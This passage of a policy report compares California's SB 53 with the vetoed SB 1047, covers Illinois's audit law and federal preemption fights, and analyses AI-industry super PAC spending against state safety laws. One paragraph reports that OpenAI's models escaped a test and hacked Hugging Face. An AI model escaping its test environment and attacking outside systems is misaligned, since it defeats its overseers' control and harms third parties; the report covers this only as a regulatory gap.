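In 2024 Newsom also commissioned a report on frontier AI policy. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who had said that SB 1047's shutdown requirement would kill open-source AI. Encode's *SB 53 Coalition Letter* (2025) makes the most of this connection, presenting SB 53 as the report's principles put into law. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is much milder than SB 1047:

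| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties for those with revenue above $500 million |
| Release | Forbidden if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained | No limit, but the developer must publish a report on the model |
| Shutdown capability | Required for models the developer controlled | Not required |
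| Outside audits | Yearly | Not required |
| Internal use | Same tests and limits as release | Large developers send the state regular risk summaries |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Whistleblowers | All employees and some contractors | Employees responsible for safety risks |
| Main fines | 10% of training cost, then 30% | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |

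Some people thought the legislature had conceded too much. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lawmakers weakened the bill after industry lobbying. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a mid-2025 draft still required audits, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) also criticised late amendments that narrowed the whistleblower provisions. "Illusion" overstates the problem, because employees the provisions don't cover keep their existing right to report violations.

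SB 53 requires little of most startups. Suppose a startup downloads an open model and adapts it to summarise medical records, using 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the law's threshold. The adapted model may count as a "frontier model", because the statute counts the computing used for the original training as well as for any later changes. But a "frontier developer" is someone who has themselves used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing. On the natural reading, the startup isn't one, so SB 53 imposes no requirements on it, and SB 1047 wouldn't have either.

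If the startup later trained its own model above the threshold with revenue still below $500 million, it would have to publish a short report covering details such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It would also have to report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. The law's fines would still not apply to it.

A company of OpenAI's size must do all of this and also:

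- publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it every year
- publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days
- summarise its risk assessments, and outside evaluators' part in them, whenever it releases a new frontier model
- send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months
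- give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns, with monthly updates on what the company has done about them.

It may remove trade secrets from what it publishes, and it needs nobody's permission to release a model.

### OpenAI's letter to Newsom

In August 2025 OpenAI wrote to Newsom proposing that California treat developers as compliant with these duties if they had made safety commitments to the federal government or under the EU's code of practice. Kwon denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only commented on how to harmonise the bill with other standards. Calvin believed OpenAI had used the letter to try to gut the bill by waiving its requirements for any company that did evaluation work with the federal government.

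Kwon was right that asking for changes is different from asking for a veto, and a company that follows the EU's code has a fair complaint about writing the same report twice. But a voluntary agreement with a federal agency need not involve publishing anything, and California's attorney general could not enforce it. Calvin's description is closer to the truth, because the exemption would have removed much of the bill's force for the companies it was aimed at. The final law contains a much smaller concession. It lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal rule, but not an EU one, in place of the state's incident reporting if the federal rule is about as strict.

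### Evidence since SB 53 took effect

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. In February the Midas Project, one of the watchdogs that OpenAI had subpoenaed, accused the company of breaking the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and the watchdog said it lacked safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required at that level. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods.

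Whoever was right, OpenAI had released the model, and the dispute was over whether it had kept a promise it wrote itself. Holding a company to its own promise is much less restrictive than the stifling regulation investors predicted. SB 53 does have a weakness, though, since a company can lower its legal risk by making vaguer promises.

That summer OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply, which Wiener called a mistake. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. SB 1047's broader definition included a model acting without a user's request in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, and it might well have covered the hack. The damage was far smaller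 than the catastrophes described in either bill, but the hack makes the House Democrats' word "hypothetical" harder to defend.

OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, calls "the AI safety law it opposed". Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, quotes the company as saying that the law should "be amended to expand safeguards". The hack had embarrassed OpenAI, so it had a reputational reason to ask. But a company that found the law crippling would probably not have asked for a stronger one.

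Illinois has enacted the audit requirement that California dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this a significant new obligation and gives the threshold as $500 million in annual revenue, which exempts small companies. Critics again objected that such laws harm innovation, as Reed (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, ‘picks winners’*.

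OpenAI, which backed the Illinois bill, has endorsed the similar laws in California, New York and Illinois as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Its support suggests that the largest developers can tolerate audits. It is also consistent with Lofgren and Eshoo's warning that when only a few big firms have to comply, those firms gain influence over the rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the audit requirement does not begin until January 2028, so the cost of a mandatory audit is still uncertain.

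## What did the industry's spending against state AI laws achieve, and how did Encode respond?

The largest developers can probably afford to comply with any one of these state laws, but their investors object more to the prospect of fifty different ones. The investors argue that a company selling AI across the country would have to follow every state's rules, and that the effort would hold American developers back while Chinese rivals carried on. Critics call this a "patchwork" and want one national standard instead.

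Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto run Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, which are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give to candidates. In a statement quoted in TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*, they called New York's RAISE Act an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would help China win the race for AI leadership.

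This argument is not very convincing when applied to the frontier safety laws. California, New York and Illinois require similar documents from the same few companies. Their deadlines for reporting incidents differ, but a developer can comply with all of them by meeting the shortest. Fifty laws would be harder to reconcile, especially if they also covered businesses that use AI but don't develop it.

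Moffatt and Vlasto also complained that the RAISE Act would handcuff the whole country, and the complaint has some merit. Encode does use state legislatures to shape national policy, and most Americans can't vote for legislators in New York or California. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that once one state has acted, others feel safer following, and that the state laws give her side leverage in Congress.

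But Encode is open to a national standard, and Revanur wants one that improves on all the state laws, including Illinois's. She objects to Congress overriding those laws without replacing them with something stronger, because that could remove the only American rules written specifically for frontier models. This is a good reply to a proposal that only bans state laws. It is less decisive against a bill that also sets serious federal rules, because people can then disagree about which rules are stronger.

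### The preemption fights

The first attempt in 2025 was a bare ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the House passed as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill, a huge budget measure. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both supported the ban, according to *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). The Senate removed the ban from the bill in July by 99 votes to 1.

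In the autumn, Republican leaders in the House tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, but gave up in early December for lack of support. On 11 December, President Trump signed an executive order in which he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them.

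An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has argued this against every federal preemption move since December. California's SB 53 took effect the month after Trump signed the order, and Illinois enacted its law the following summer. The administration can still pressure states, however. The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Colorado's law has become the test case in court, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*.

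Encode responded by organising opponents of preemption. Its partners included Americans for Responsible Innovation, another AI advocacy group, and Adam Billen ran monthly calls that Revanur says reached hundreds of allies. By May 2026 she was calling the campaign "our third preemption rodeo". She told 80,000 Hours that it is much easier to unite people with different aims against a common enemy than behind a common proposal. She claimed only that Encode had contributed to the 99–1 vote, which seems about right, since a result like that takes far more than one small nonprofit.

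Revanur also said that supporters of preemption had failed to offer any framework that could split her coalition. About a week later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that came closer to doing so. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would preempt state laws for three years, and GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported that this would apply only to laws on AI development. In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year.

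Those audits would be more frequent than Illinois's and go well beyond anything in SB 53, so the draft offered roughly the kind of trade that Revanur had said might get her side to negotiate. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Members of Encode's coalition have not yet received a federal offer that they find difficult to reject.

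The state laws remain in force for now. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork to survive the Democrats' victory in the November midterms, but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

### Who paid, and for what

Leading the Future launched in August 2025, less than two months after the Senate vote, and said it had $100 million. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity. In its press release, the group promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States, and the people who support them. Moore (2025), in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook*, describes a mixture of super PACs and nonprofits modelled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, for which Vlasto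 was a spokesman.

Moffatt and Vlasto said at the launch that "a vast force" was trying to slow AI down, keep its benefits from American workers and "erect a patchwork of regulation". SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the group wanted to counter "doomer" voices. Encode was at most a very small part of any such force. The donors behind AI safety groups were rich, but they had no election operation comparable to the one Moffatt and Vlasto were announcing. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the tech trade group Chamber of Progress, offered a narrower explanation in Rogelberg (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. He thinks the investors were reacting to Anthropic's support for state laws.

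The day after Leading the Future's launch became public, Meta announced its own super PAC for California, with tens of millions of dollars for candidates who favour light regulation. It has since funded others, including one in Texas and one it shares with Google, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), which carries an NPR report.

The reported donors to Leading the Future are Brockman and his wife Anna, not OpenAI, though headlines often treat it as the company's super PAC. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, lists the couple among its biggest donors, alongside Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. OpenAI still has close ties to the group. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, helped found it, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future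 stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. Revanur accused OpenAI of "trying to have it both ways". Many of its employees evidently agreed, because their protests led Brockman to pull a further $25 million donation.

Election spending, lobbying and issue advertising are all ways to influence AI law. AI super PACs on all sides spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 cycle, by the count that Stan cites. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia spent a combined $50.9 million on lobbying in 2025, according to WYSU, though the larger companies lobby on much besides AI. In September 2026, Moore reported that a group backed by Andreessen and Brockman claimed to have $50 million for advertising campaigns in favour of data centres.

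None of the reported spending targeted Encode by name, because super PACs report spending for or against candidates. Leading the Future's launch statement and its statement on the RAISE Act don't mention Encode either. The group instead targeted one of Encode's most important allies.

### The Alex Bores race

Bores, the Assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act, once worked for the data company Palantir. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for a safe congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future made him its first big target and said in an early ad that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation".

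Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that by February the group had spent $1.1 million attacking him, and that the Democratic arm of Public First Action, a group that Anthropic funds, was entering the race with $450,000 on his side. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) puts the two networks' eventual spending on the race at $21.3 million. Other totals are higher because they include more groups. Rogelberg gives $27 million, and NPR's figure of more than $29 million covers AI and tech groups generally.

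Leading the Future accounted for about $8.2 million of this. By any of these counts, most of the AI money in the race supported Bores, but on 23 June he finished second to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, who won with 39% of the vote.

Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash then carried Bores "within a few thousand votes" of a seat in Congress. Calvin also said the group had not celebrated Bores's defeat, which he took as a sign that it knew it wasn't responsible. When Axios asked about the result, Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who want a national framework.

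Calvin is probably right that the attacks made Bores famous. NPR reached a similar conclusion, and the attacks began before his supporters started spending. But Calvin doesn't mention that Bores also had at least $13 million in support from super PACs by June, which must have raised his profile too. Lasher had been the favourite and had $10 million of help from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor, so it is hard to say that Leading the Future's money decided the race.

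The group did not get a friendlier congressman either. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he supports a moratorium on building data centres. On the night he won, he told both AI companies that he would not take his cues from either. Hashim and Irwin report that he has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

The best argument for the spending is that it warned other politicians. Molly White, a researcher who tracks tech companies' political money, told NPR before the vote that the winning side would use the result as a threat. Kovacevich thinks one network was signaling that politicians who lead a push for regulation without the industry's input will become targets, and the other that someone will defend them. Bores said his opponents had tried to make people afraid and had failed.

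Deterrence is hard to measure, since legislators rarely announce that they have dropped a bill. The visible evidence favours Bores's view. Fiefia, who had made an issue of AI super PAC money, won his race for the Utah Senate on the day Bores lost. Two weeks later Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's audit law. But OpenAI supported that law, so signing it took less courage than it might have a year earlier.

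### Was it a paper tiger?

In an interview recorded on 26 and 28 May 2026, according to Encode, Revanur had already said that the super PACs spending against regulation looked "more and more like a paper tiger day by day". She argued that money can win elections when the public already agrees or isn't paying attention. Fairshake had succeeded, she said, because few people base their vote on cryptocurrency, but AI was becoming too prominent and too unpopular for the same plan to work.

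Bores's defeat four weeks later counted against this view but didn't refute it. She had not predicted that he would win, and he lost to a man with much the same position on AI. Events that autumn fit her view better. Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter, though its network still had more than $20 million in cash. Conway regretted donating, according to his spokesman. By mid-October the group had even spent $200,000 on a congressman who co-sponsored a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act.

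The group spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina whom her opponent called "Data Center Darline". It was the group's largest spending on a competitive general election race, and she lost in November. Most of its other spending that autumn went to safe seats, where it could back winners without affecting the results. Chow (2026) says in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped the Democrats and that the pro-AI super PACs struggled to turn money into wins. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan.

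These results support Revanur's conclusion better than her explanation of it. If crypto money works because voters don't care about crypto, Fairshake should have done well again. But White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that about half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White thinks the industry has long padded its win rate with easy races, which makes the record that impressed Revanur less impressive. Most Republicans supported by either side's AI super PACs also lost in November, so a bad year for Republicans may explain as much of the results as the public's view of AI does.

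Her phrase also describes the industry's lobbying poorly. In the same conversation with 80,000 Hours, Revanur said that Encode can do everything right and still "get clobbered by industry", because an army of lobbyists arrives with relationships going back 10 or 15 years. Encode lost SB 53's audit requirement in this kind of negotiation. Leading the Future's election spending achieved very little, but companies can still weaken a bill through lobbying.

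### The money on Encode's side

The AI safety camp also has super PACs, as Encode's critics could point out. By late June 2026, safety groups had spent nearly $28 million on elections, compared with $22 million from groups like Leading the Future, according to figures Rogelberg cites. Anthropic announced $20 million for Public First Action in February, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the related super PAC network. Newer groups, such as Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, joined that autumn. Public First put another $3 million into a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener's run for Congress.

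Sledge notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using its money on elections. This is a real restriction, though a gift that covers a group's other costs can free up other donors' money for elections. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts Anthropic among a small set of donors who have given more than $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits to get the policies they prefer. Anthropic sells AI and competes with OpenAI, so even if it is sincere about safety, it has commercial interests in how the government regulates both companies.

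This makes it harder to present the fight as small nonprofits against rich companies. In New York, the safety side had more money. The "vast force" that Moffatt and Vlasto described in 2025 now does have an election operation, although much of it was built to oppose theirs.

Encode has no known role in it. The reports by Sledge, Rogelberg, and Hashim and Irwin name donors, recipients and affiliated groups on both sides, but not Encode. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that Encode was "keeping an eye out" for candidates who take catastrophic risk seriously, but she described no spending on them. Encode's policy of refusing corporate money would also rule out a gift from Anthropic itself.

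Encode's interests overlap with those of the safety super PACs. Anthropic says that Public First Action opposes federal efforts to freeze state laws "without adequate federal safeguards", which is nearly the same as Encode's position. Both supported Wiener's and Bores's work and draw support from people who worry about AI risk, including employees of the AI companies. Some people may well give to both, but shared donors would not show that Encode had any say in how the super PACs spent their money.
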